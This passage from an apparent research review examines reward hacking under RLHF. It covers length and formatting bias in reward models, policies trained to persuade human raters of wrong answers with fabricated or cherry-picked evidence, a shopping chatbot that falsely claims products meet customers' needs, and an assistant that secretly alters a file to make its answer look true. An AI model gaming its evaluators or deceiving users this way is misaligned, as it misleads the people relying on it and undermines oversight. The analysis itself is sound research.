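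The repeat runs also test the formula for how far a feature moves, gσ²/β. Tripling β should cut the growth in length to a third and leave length's share of the reward gain unchanged. The share stayed roughly the same on Stack and RLCD, but the formula was a poor guide to the growth in length, which fell from 130 tokens to 20 on WebGPT and from 54 to 47 on Stack, and rose from 35 to 38 on RLCD. The training setup probably explains some of the mismatch. Answers on Stack were close to the 256-token limit in both runs, and training lasted only 150 to 200 steps, which may be too few to reach the exact solution.

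### How easy was length to change?

One of Singhal and colleagues' baselines allows a rough estimate of ease of change, which they did not measure directly. They drew eight answers to each prompt from the model before PPO and kept the longest. If the lengths of answers to a prompt follow a bell curve, the longest of eight is on average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. Dividing the baseline's increase in average length by 1.4 gives a standard deviation of about 29 tokens on WebGPT, 32 on Stack and 41 on RLCD.

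Length was easy to change, in the sense that it took little KL divergence from the reference policy. A policy that always gives the longest of eight answers has a divergence of at most log 8 − 7/8, or about 1.2, and on RLCD this is enough to double the average length. A policy needs a divergence of 3.9, more than three times as much, to always solve a problem that it originally solved one time in 50.

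The growth on WebGPT is harder to explain this way, since an increase of 130 tokens is about 4.5 standard deviations, well outside the model's usual range of lengths. The length limits may be partly responsible. Singhal and colleagues cut WebGPT answers off at 156 tokens in training but allowed 256 in testing, so the reward model never scored how the policy ended an answer longer than 156 tokens.

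Testing the concentration prediction requires comparing features within the same training run, but these figures cover only one feature. Singhal and colleagues did not measure the spread of correctness or its weight in the reward. Their split between length and everything else also can't show whether the prediction holds, because the formula gives the reward gained through a feature as g²σ²/β. Length could supply most of the gain because the reward model valued it highly, because it varied widely, or both.

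### Where the reward model's preference comes from

In all three datasets, the longer answer won somewhat more often than the shorter one. On WebGPT it won only 55.7 per cent of the time, yet the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72 among answers to the same prompt.

These two numbers are compatible because a correlation does not measure how strong a preference is. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that had learned only that the longer answer wins 55.7 per cent of the time would score that answer about 0.23 points higher. This gap is small, but all the variation in the model's scores would come from length. The high correlation on WebGPT therefore suggests that the reward model had learned little besides length. Its low accuracy also suggests this, since it predicted the annotators' choice in only 61.5 per cent of held-out pairs.

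Singhal and colleagues traced how this happens by following individual training pairs over several passes through the data and recording how far the reward model scored the preferred answer above the other. For most pairs the gap stayed close to zero, so the reward model never learned to tell the answers apart. When it was confident, it usually gave the longer answer the higher score, whether or not that was the preferred one. The reward model had learned to reward length from a small set of easy examples and applied this to the rest.

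They then tried to remove the preference by changing the data. Balancing each dataset so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones brought the correlation to about −0.1 on WebGPT and Stack. But accuracy on WebGPT fell to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing, and the correlation on RLCD remained at 0.62. Another method added pairs in which an answer to the right prompt beats an answer to a different prompt, so that the reward model has to learn whether an answer fits its prompt. This reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 without any loss of accuracy. Training only on pairs for which the reward model had low confidence lowered both the correlation and the accuracy.

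In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) provide further evidence that the preference comes largely from the data. They estimated how each training pair affected a reward model's reliance on style, reweighted the pairs accordingly, and retrained the model. This greatly reduced its reliance on length and formatting without any new comparisons. Weights calculated for a reward model with 9 billion parameters also worked on versions with 2 and 27 billion, and partly on a different model family.

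The choice of training algorithm matters less. When Singhal and colleagues applied direct preference optimisation to the same comparisons, answers still grew, but less than under PPO. They went from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. The researchers also trained a reward model to prefer harmless answers. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, perhaps because refusals are short and harmless, and PPO with that reward model did not lengthen answers. Whether reinforcement learning lengthens answers therefore depends on what the evaluator rewards.

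### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues also tried changing the training without changing the reward model. They tripled the KL penalty, rescaled the rewards, discarded answers above a certain length, and subtracted points for length. Where training succeeded, WebGPT answers averaged 120 to 128 tokens instead of 230, but the effect on Stack was small. In every successful run, answers were still longer than before PPO and earned less reward than in the standard run. Discarding or penalising long answers often stopped the reward from rising at all. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that a penalty that shortened answers also made the model overconfident.

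Changes to the data worked better in one case. On Stack, PPO with the balanced reward model produced answers averaging 148 tokens, down from 203 before PPO. The policy was able to raise its reward in other ways once longer answers no longer scored higher. On RLCD, where the balanced reward model still scored longer answers higher, answers grew to 82 tokens.

### Rewarding length alone

In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers more the closer they were to a target length. The targets were 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. A panel of simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models then compared each trained policy's answers with those of the model before PPO.

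| Share of comparisons won against the model before PPO | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| The same, without the KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight answers, without PPO | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward that measured only length did about as well as one learned from thousands of comparisons. The simulated annotators may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD the policy trained for length with the KL penalty wrote shorter answers than the two alternatives below it in the table and still won more often.

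Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty was the deciding factor. Without it, the policy can reach the target length by repeating itself. Repetition is improbable under the reference policy, so it incurs a larger KL penalty than adding description does. This resembles Miller and colleagues' case of a symptom that is hard to fake. Here the symptom is length, the cause is having more to say, and the KL penalty discourages padding.

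### Lists, bold text, emojis and links

Evaluators also reward surface features other than length. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, ACL 2025) first measured which features were more common in the answers that people and models chose. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, the winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. Lists appeared in 39 per cent of the winners and 32 per cent of the losers, and bold text in 8 and 5 per cent. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, where GPT-4 was the judge, bold text appeared in 43 per cent of the winners and 17 per cent of the losers.

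These comparisons do not isolate the effect of formatting, because better models may also use more of it. Zhang and colleagues therefore made 200 pairs for each feature by removing it from answers that contained it, then asked each evaluator to compare the two versions. An evaluator that ignored formatting would prefer the original half of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

| Preference for the version with the feature (%) | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
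|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 75.0 |
| Pairwise-model | 97.0 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 84.8 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 64.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 62.0 |

The figure for GPT-4 on lists is uncertain, since the separate counts of wins and ties give 71. All the evaluators below GPT-4 in the table are open-source models built on Llama 3 or 3.1. All six favour bold text, but they differ on emojis and links. ArmoRM, which scores several aspects of an answer's content separately, is close to neutral on lists and emojis. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove other biases, prefers lists more strongly than the original does.

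Formatting can outweigh content. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two correct solutions to a problem about the length of a building's shadow. It preferred the slightly more rigorous one, but switched to the other after the researchers put parts of it in bold.

Matched pairs of this kind come closer to measuring reward weight than the winning and losing answers do, because only the formatting changes. But a win rate measures how often an evaluator prefers a feature, not by how many points. Bold text would have a win rate of 100 per cent whether a reward model always added a hundredth of a point for it or always added ten points.

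### A few hundred examples

Zhang and colleagues next asked how much biased data a reward model needs to acquire such a preference. They started with 71,600 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, after removing every answer that contained the formatting feature. They added a few pairs in which the formatted version of an answer beats the plain one, and trained a reward model on the mixture.

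| Biased pairs added | Preference for bold (%) | Preference for lists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |

The last row corresponds to about 500 pairs, and about 100 were enough to give the reward model a clear preference for lists. Zhang and colleagues also note that the reward model still favoured bold text after they had removed every example of it. However, it did so in 57.5 per cent of 200 test pairs, which is only just distinguishable from chance.

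The experiment makes the bias easy to learn, because every added pair favours the formatted answer, the two answers differ only in formatting, and no other pair in the data contains that formatting. Real comparison data is less one-sided but can contain many more examples of the feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork v0.2, a dataset behind many open-source reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time.

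Formatting may also be particularly easy for a reward model to learn. *SteerRM* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate, more interpretable features, to locate features that respond to formatting marks such as the asterisks around bold text. These features appear in early layers and carry over well from one reward model to another. However, these findings are about the evaluator and don't show how hard it would be for the policy to change its formatting.

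### How selection and training exploit the preference

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n answers to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score. Zhang and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B-it, which already formatted heavily, using a reward model with implanted preferences for bold text and lists. Raising n from 1 to 256 increased the share of selected answers with bold text from 42.8 to 51.9 per cent and the share with lists from 57.1 to 64.4 per cent.

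These increases are surprisingly small. If the model had used bold text in about 43 per cent of its answers to every prompt, each set of 256 would almost certainly have contained around a hundred such answers to choose from. So either the reward model's scores depended more on other things, or formatting depended mainly on the prompt, in which case most sets would have been nearly all bold or nearly all plain, leaving little to select. Ease of change therefore has to be measured among answers to the same prompt, but Zhang and colleagues do not report that figure.

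Training had a much larger effect. A model that rarely used bold text was trained in three ways with the same reward model: offline DPO, iterative DPO and PPO. In offline DPO, the starting model writes all the answers, the reward model ranks them, and training uses the best and worst answer to each prompt. Iterative DPO repeats this process in rounds, with fresh answers from the latest policy. Every policy was also tested on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and programming (HumanEval).

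| | Answers with bold (%) | Answers with lists (%) | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4 | 27.0 | 76.9 | 30.0 | 63.4 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 79.4 | 31.4 | 63.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9 | 55.6 | 80.5 | 30.7 | 62.8 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 73.6 | 30.6 | 64.0 |

In the iterative and PPO runs, the use of both kinds of formatting rose by at least 20 percentage points, while no test score moved by more than four. The concentration prediction implies this pattern if correctness is hard to change. Zhang and colleagues offer the same explanation, that formatting is "usually easier to manipulate" than quality, but they did not measure how easy either was to change or how many points the reward model gave for correct mathematics or code. The training prompts were general instructions, so the reward for solving such problems may have been small.

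Bold text and lists allow a sharper test, and the prediction fits them poorly. The reward model scored answers with bold text higher in 83 per cent of matched pairs and answers with lists higher in 80 per cent, so by that measure it rewarded the two about equally. Before training, however, only 0.37 per cent of answers contained bold text, while 27 per cent contained lists. The variance of a feature that is either present or absent is p(1 − p), where p is how often it occurs. If variance is used to estimate how easy a feature is to change, lists were about 53 times as easy to change as bold text. Yet in the PPO run bold text rose by 22 percentage points and lists by 20.

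Bold text and lists were equally rewarded and moved by the same amount, although bold text had hardly varied beforehand. This counts against the prediction, but the theory can still account for it if the reward model actually gave more points for bold text. In the exact solution, training multiplies the odds of a feature by e^(extra reward/β). The odds of bold text rose by a factor of about 79 and those of lists by about 2.4, so bold text would have to earn about five times as many points as a list. This is plausible, since Zhang and colleagues found that the preference for bold text dominated when they implanted both preferences in equal amounts, so they used twice as many list examples. They report only win rates, but anyone with the reward model could check by comparing how many points each feature adds on average.

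The penalty in that PPO run was also very weak, with β starting at 0.01, so a reward of only 0.04 points could offset the initial rarity of bold text. Training could also find bold text easily, since 60,000 prompts would yield more than 200 bold answers even if the policy never changed. When the penalty for changing behaviour is this small, how easy each change is has little influence on where training ends up, and reward weights matter more.

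### Current reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years, and many now curate their data to prevent it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models. Four were recent and near the top of a public leaderboard, and the fifth was older and based on DeBERTa, a smaller language model. For each problem in a set of school mathematics problems, they compared an incorrect solution with a correct one of similar length (about 170 to 180 words) and with a wordier version of the correct one (477 words).

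The older reward model did no better than chance at choosing the correct solution when it was concise, but usually chose it when it was wordy. Several of the newer ones were instead more likely to reject a correct solution if it was long. Fein and colleagues attribute this to the curation of the training data, which seems to have overcorrected for the earlier bias.

On a broader set of prompts, however, the newer reward models can still favour length. The correlation between score and length was 0.61 for the older model and 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B, a newer one. These figures are hard to interpret because they pool answers to different prompts. If a reward model gives higher scores to all answers on topics that call for long ones, the correlation rises. This doesn't affect training, because adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged.

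Fein and colleagues also measured the correlation between reward and length among 64 answers to the same prompt. Its absolute value averaged 0.10 across the five reward models, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 in the 2023 study. The decline is large, though the comparison is loose because the prompts and models differ. This within-prompt correlation is the more relevant measure because, for small changes, the shift in a feature equals its covariance with the reward among answers to the same prompt, divided by β. If β and the spreads of lengths and scores were the same as in 2023, a correlation of 0.10 would make answers grow less than a fifth as fast. Fein and colleagues did not train a policy to test this.

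Reward models trained on less carefully curated data still strongly prefer longer, more heavily formatted answers. Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained one on Skywork v0.2 and tested it on RM-Bench, which presents each correct and incorrect answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. The model chose the correct answer 87.6 per cent of the time when that answer was more elaborate, 70.6 per cent when the styles matched, and only 42.4 per cent when the incorrect answer was more elaborate, which is worse than guessing. Retraining with the new weights raised this last figure to 56.6 per cent but lowered accuracy to 73.6 per cent when the correct answer was more elaborate.

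The 42.4 per cent matters for the concentration prediction. The theory is most useful when a feature with a small weight moves a long way because it is easy to change. But if style often outweighs correctness in the score itself, a theory based on reward weights alone would also predict longer and more heavily formatted answers. The evidence on length and formatting shows that reward models valued the features that moved. We can infer much less from it about whether ease of change determined how far each one moved.

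### Is a longer answer a better one?

Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that optimising for length may be legitimate, because longer answers can be more informative. In one of their examples, the model was asked which mixture a strong magnet would separate. Before PPO, it answered "paper cups and plastic cups". After PPO, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then spent a long paragraph going through the other options. The longer answer was better, though it did not need all of the extra length to be right.

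One way to separate length from quality is to lengthen an answer without adding anything to it and ask people whether they prefer the result. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for 100 questions from Chatbot Arena. They had a language model rewrite answers to be wordier, or to use lists, while keeping the content as close to the original as possible. Three people judged each pair. The researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models, all trained on Skywork v0.2, and three language models acting as judges.

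The reward models agreed with the human majority about lists in about 85 per cent of pairs, so a policy that learns to use more lists may be giving people what they want. Bharadwaj and colleagues found substantially more disagreement about length. Length and vagueness were also the two features on which the language-model judges differed most from people. This casts doubt on studies that use such judges to show that longer answers are better, including the comparison in which a reward for length alone did as well as a reward model.

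The strongest evidence that good answers need not be long comes from Stack, where the policy trained with the balanced reward model averaged 148 tokens per answer and the standard PPO policy averaged 257. Simulated annotators preferred the shorter answers in 57 per cent of comparisons, and any bias they have towards length would have worked against those answers. Most of the standard policy's extra length was therefore unnecessary, at least in the annotators' judgement. On RLCD, the policy trained on balanced data also wrote shorter answers than the standard one, but won only 44 per cent of comparisons. Some of the omitted length may have been useful, although a judge biased towards length could produce the same result.

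## Arguments that persuade without being right

A rater can easily see that an answer is long or full of bullet points, but checking its argument may take much more work. A rater who is short of time has to judge the argument partly by how convincing it sounds, so training on such ratings could make arguments more convincing without making them more accurate. The honest-alternative prediction implies this should happen less when the policy can find the right answer and the evaluator can recognise it.

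In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF has this effect on real people, using two reading comprehension settings and one programming setting. They call the effect "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended", because the developers do nothing to encourage it.

### Three minutes to judge an argument

The reading questions come from QuALITY, a dataset of passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Each question originally had four options, and three to five people with no time limit had established which was correct. Wen and colleagues kept the correct option and the wrong option with the most votes. The model had to choose one and argue for it.

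They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 531 examples of answers with arguments, then trained it with PPO in two separate runs, each with its own reward model. The task-specific reward model was trained to imitate people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions. The general one was trained on 38,716 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users.

To find out how the trained policies affected people, Wen and colleagues hired 45 evaluators through the freelance site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They kept 35 after a trial round, dropping those who were very inaccurate, especially if they agreed with every argument. The raters judged answers that the policies gave to 250 questions before and after training. For each answer, they saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide. A passage of 5,000 tokens runs to more than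 3,500 words, so few raters could have read it all in that time. They stated their confidence that the answer was right, and anything above 50 per cent counted as approval. A correct judgement earned $3 and an incorrect one $1.50.

| | General reward model | Task-specific reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
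| Approval of wrong answers, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% |

Accuracy barely changed in either run. The last row covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a difference in question difficulty can't explain the increase. The raters didn't make less effort either, since they used the full three minutes in both cases. The error rate rose for 76 per cent of raters with the general reward model and 71 per cent with the task-specific one.

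The error rate counts both right answers that raters reject and wrong answers that they approve, so combining it with the approval rate gives a rough estimate of how approval of right answers changed. If about half of the answers were right throughout, the general run raised approval of right answers by 2 points and of wrong answers by 17. In the task-specific run, approval of right answers fell by about 10 points while approval of wrong answers rose by about 22. (The increases for wrong answers differ from those in the table because they cover all wrong answers.) An error rate of 58.5 per cent is worse than random guessing. With only 250 questions, some of this may be chance, but the training clearly did more than make every argument slightly more convincing.

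### Better fabrications

Wen and colleagues found that the policy tended to fabricate evidence both before and after RLHF, but that its earlier fabrications were sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to the answer. In one pair of examples, the policy invented support for the same wrong answer about a character's disguise before and after RLHF. The rater noted that the earlier evidence did "not support Answer A", but found that the later evidence stated the point directly.

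The trained policy was also better at selecting real passages. In one story, beings called Belphins are robots, but both policies argued that they were an alien race. A rater rejected the untrained policy's quotation because it was irrelevant to whether the Belphins were robots. The trained policy quoted other parts of the story, and the rater concluded that it had provided the necessary evidence.

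The trained policy's arguments were also more consistent. Before training, an argument sometimes began by supporting one option and ended by supporting the other, which exposed the error. After training, the arguments supported one option throughout, and their flaws in reasoning were harder to spot. Some of this is better writing, and it would have helped readers if the answers had been right. It counts as gaming here because it raised approval while accuracy stayed the same.

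Wen and colleagues also trained a policy that was rewarded only for choosing the correct option. Raters judged its answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy rose, but approval rose only slightly, and wrong answers gained much less approval than in the main runs. Since the reward did not depend on the arguments, they were generally unconvincing, and many raters said they were unsure. Wen and colleagues conclude that flaws in the reward models had taught the other policies to exploit human weaknesses.

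### A story that the reward model never received

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) wanted to build on this experiment but found problems when they re-ran it, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* With roughly the original settings and the general reward model, they reproduced the pattern in training, with the reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. But each of their trained policies gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. The fine-tuned model that Wen and colleagues had published as the starting point already answered B 88.5 per cent of the time.

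A likely cause is that the code cut each story off at 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage, to fit the model's length limit. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories and judge whether the shortened one still contained enough information to settle the question. It judged that 88.6 per cent of the training examples and 86.4 per cent of the validation examples did not. GPT-4o can make mistakes, but given the full stories it chose the right option more than 90 per cent of the time.

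A policy that answered every remaining question correctly and guessed on the others would score about 56 per cent. The original policy started at about 52 per cent, so honest reading could have raised its score by only a few points, unless the wording of the options contained clues to the answers.

The reward models had even less information. During PPO, both received the question, the two options and the policy's answer, but none of the story. The task-specific reward model had also learned from examples without the story. Neither could check whether a quotation was real or whether the story supported the answer. A table in the original paper lists the training inputs without the story, but it does so even for the policy, which received part of it, so a reader could easily mistake the omission for shorthand.

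Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup for the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, which required switching to Llama-3.1-8B because Llama 2 can't process such long inputs. They also told the policy to reason before choosing an option. In a new prompt, they told the reward model to judge whether the answer was correct and to distrust any quotation that did not match the story word for word.

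In this version, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent as the reward rose. An appendix instead gives a rise from 36 to 70 per cent. The policy sometimes ran out of space before stating its choice, particularly early in training. The 36 per cent figure probably counts those answers as wrong, because guessing would score about 50 per cent.

Chandna and colleagues also ran an ablation, a test that removes one change to see what difference it makes. They kept the new model and prompts, but again truncated the story for the policy and withheld it from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall. They conclude that reward hacking had already disappeared, since they define it as rising reward with falling accuracy.

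By the definition used here, the gaming had not disappeared. Chandna and colleagues' notes on the plots indicate that the reward still rose, although accuracy did not. Wen and colleagues' main finding was likewise that accuracy had barely changed, not that it had fallen. The ablation also fits poorly with Chandna and colleagues' summary, which attributes the reward hacking in the original simulation entirely to the missing information. By their own definition, the new model and prompts were enough to remove the reward hacking while the information was still missing.

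The larger result is the gap between the ablation and the full repair. Restoring the stories raised the policy's accuracy from near chance to nearly three-quarters. But nobody showed the repaired policy's arguments to human raters. More than a quarter of its answers were still wrong, and those might be as misleading as before, or more so. Chandna and colleagues also repaired only one of the three settings, citing a lack of computing power, since each run needed eight high-end processors for about three days.

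### How realistic was it?

Chandna and colleagues posted a longer version of the re-examination on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, including a reply from the original team. The team argues that its setup is realistic because truncation is common in popular training software and many companies can't afford to train on long texts. It also says it deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article, as earlier studies of human oversight had done.

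The team points out in its reply that nobody prompted the policy to deceive, fine-tuned it on deception or explicitly rewarded deception. It regards the reward models' flaws as part of the design of a "model organism", a system built to have a problem that researchers want to study. It still considers the deception of human raters unintended, because a reward model's flaws differ substantially from a person's, but accepts that intentionality is "a spectrum".

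The point about intent is reasonable. Developers can use a reward that is easy to exploit without wanting anyone to exploit it, and most reward hacking arises this way. The defence of realism is weaker. Raters with three minutes can still search a passage for a quotation, and those in Wen and colleagues' own study had the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. Chandna and colleagues point out that in the earlier debate experiments the reply cites, judges without the full story had other help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations.

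The defence is also hard to reconcile with the original paper's claim to study behaviour that "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices". Other researchers have relied on that description. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how policies respond to changes in reward, cites the experiment as a real-world demonstration that a flawed reward can make a policy shift abruptly to a new style, which it calls "Persuasive Sophistry". But the human study compared only the start and end of training, so it can't distinguish an abrupt shift from a gradual one. And if the shift occurs only when the evaluator has no access to the source text, it is much weaker evidence about RLHF in general than about that kind of training.

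Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people, and they say that training on user feedback has already done so in commercial systems. But they doubt that this experiment shows how often it happens when developers train on paid annotators' judgements.

### Possible for the policy, visible to the evaluator

The theory explains why accuracy hardly moved in the original experiment. If the reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and equally convincing arguments are available for both, then both get the same rewards and training doesn't change the ratio between them. Arguments that sound better still get higher rewards, so they become more common for both right and wrong answers. Approval therefore rises while accuracy stays the same, even if the policy has access to the whole story.

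If the reward model could recognise right answers and gave them an extra 0.2 points, then at β = 0.1 a policy that was evenly split on a question would go from 50 to 88 per cent accuracy. But the policy can only make that gain on new questions if something in the prompt distinguishes the two options. If it has only the first page of a story, and that page is consistent with either answer, it can memorise the answers to the training questions but can't learn a rule that works on new ones.

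The original setup therefore made it nearly impossible for the policy to be honest, and the reward model couldn't detect honesty, so persuasion was almost the only way to earn more reward. The improvement after the repair fits the honest-alternative prediction, but because the repair removed both obstacles at once, we can't tell which one mattered. Researchers could separate the two by giving the full story to the policy but not to the reward model.

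Accuracy might rise somewhat even then, because a true answer may be easier to defend. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measured what models believed about a question before asking them to argue about it, and found that they were more persuasive when defending the position they already held. In direct comparisons, however, arguments against a model's own beliefs tended to get higher quality ratings. If these results carry over to correct answers, rewarding models for persuading the evaluator would slightly favour honesty, but rewarding them for the quality of their arguments might favour dishonesty.

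Other papers examine what the evaluator can't see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* describes an assistant that gives a pleasing answer and secretly alters a file so that the answer appears to be true. If the evaluator sees the answer and the altered file but not the alteration, reinforcement learning encourages the trick. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) makes a similar point about explanations. A reward model that receives only the finished text can't detect whether an explanation describes how the language model reached its answer, so a made-up one may score just as well. The paper proposes giving the reward model an analysis of which parts of the input influenced the answer.

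### A sales assistant that knows the stock

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, came closer to isolating visibility and included a human study. In their main task, a chatbot advises customers in an online shop. It has a full table of the products' features and prices, so it can always give an honest answer. The customer doesn't have the table, so someone who needs a television with 8K resolution, for example, has to rely on what the chatbot says about each model.

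Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on two kinds of feedback. In standard RLHF, the evaluator compares conversations as soon as they end. In their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model first simulates what happens after the purchase, so the evaluator knows whether the product met the customer's needs. A separate language model instance played the evaluator in both cases, and only the evaluator's information changed.

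When a chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, simulated customers' satisfaction rose during training while the true value of their decisions fell below zero. In one example, this chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none of the three in stock did. The chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that none of them had it.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people through the research platform Prolific for ten shopping scenarios and randomly assigned them to one of the two chatbots. Participants rated the service after making their decision. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. The true value of a decision was 0 if the participant bought nothing and −1 if the product did not meet the requirement. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid,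 so the best purchase scored 1.

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either one. But one chatbot left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Its first ratings did not correlate significantly with the true value of the decision, while the other chatbot's did.

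The study's training feedback came from simulated people, and its human participants chose from a short list of questions and received chatbot replies written in advance. The human study also had no group that used the untrained chatbot, so it can't show directly that RLHF made advice to real people worse. An evaluator who knows the outcome can both recognise honest advice and catch false claims. When honest and false answers compete, the theory treats these two effects as the same change, because the answers' relative frequency depends only on the difference in their rewards. The result therefore supports the weak-evaluator prediction as much as the honest-alternative one.

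The experiments can be set out by what each side had to work with.

| | Evaluator can't recognise the right answer | Evaluator can recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy usually lacks the facts** | Wen and colleagues, main runs; Chandna and colleagues, truncated run | Wen and colleagues, run on true correctness |
| **Policy has the facts** | Liang and colleagues, immediate feedback | Chandna and colleagues, repaired run; Liang and colleagues, hindsight feedback |

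This assumes that Wen and colleagues used the same shortened stories when they trained on true correctness, which they do not specify. The left-hand column suggests that giving the policy the facts does not prevent gaming if the evaluator can't recognise the truth. In the right-hand column, gaming was weaker or absent on the researchers' measures, even where the policy usually lacked the facts. Across these studies, whether the evaluator could recognise the truth seems to have mattered more than whether the policy had the facts. The comparison is loose because the tasks and measures differ, and almost any theory would predict less persuasion in the run on true correctness, which did not reward it.

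### Is persuasion easy to change?

Wen and colleagues' result could also fit the concentration prediction if persuasiveness was easier to change than correctness. Persuasiveness seems to have been fairly easy to change, since raters approved 46.7 per cent of the wrong answers in the comparison even before training with the general reward model. A policy whose wrong answers always won approval would need a KL divergence of at least log(1/0.467), or about 0.8, from the original policy on those answers. The true figure could be much higher if the convincing arguments were concentrated on a few questions.

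Correctness was not obviously much harder to change. The starting model answered B 88.5 per cent of the time, so always choosing the right answer would require a divergence of at least 2.2 on questions where A was right, but only about 0.1 where B was right. If each letter is right half the time, the average is about 1.1. This too is a minimum, and it leaves out the main difficulty, which is identifying the questions where A is right. The missing stories and the blind reward model explain the unchanged accuracy even if correctness was not much harder to change.

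A better measurement would have people judge each of several arguments from the untrained policy for the same wrong answer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did something similar on a much larger scale, though with political opinions instead of questions that have a right answer. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults reported their views before and after talking to language models that tried to change their minds. The researchers used more than 56,000 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far each reply would change a person's mind. The chatbot then generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

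Choosing the best of 12 replies added 2.3 percentage points to the average change in opinion for openly available models with only basic conversational training. The smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as one version of the much larger GPT-4o. This selection departs from the model's usual behaviour by a KL divergence of at most about 1.6 per reply, so a moderate departure was enough for a substantial gain in persuasion.

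The same method added only 0.6 points for commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more consistent replies, which leaves less variation to choose from. That would fit the concentration prediction. Alternatively, the reward model may have been less accurate at ranking their replies.

Much of the persuasion seems to have come from the number of factual claims. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. With this instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Selecting replies with the reward model also increased the number of claims. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A model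 can add claims more easily if they don't have to be true, and people had little chance to check them in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average.

Debate can make false claims less effective, because a model argues for each side and can point out the other's mistakes. According to *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), the central finding of research on debate is that training debaters to be more persuasive helps a judge identify the truth. Wen and colleagues' raters heard only one side. An invented quotation might convince a rater who has three minutes and hears no opposing argument, but in a debate, an opponent who has read the story could point out that the quotation isn't in it.

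## Code and mathematics written for the checker

Checkers for code and mathematics often follow a rule that anyone can read, such as running a set of tests or counting correct steps, whereas researchers can only infer what raises a reward model's score from the scores themselves. Someone who knows a checker's rule can therefore identify before training which part of the score a policy could raise without doing better work.

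### Passing the two simplest tests

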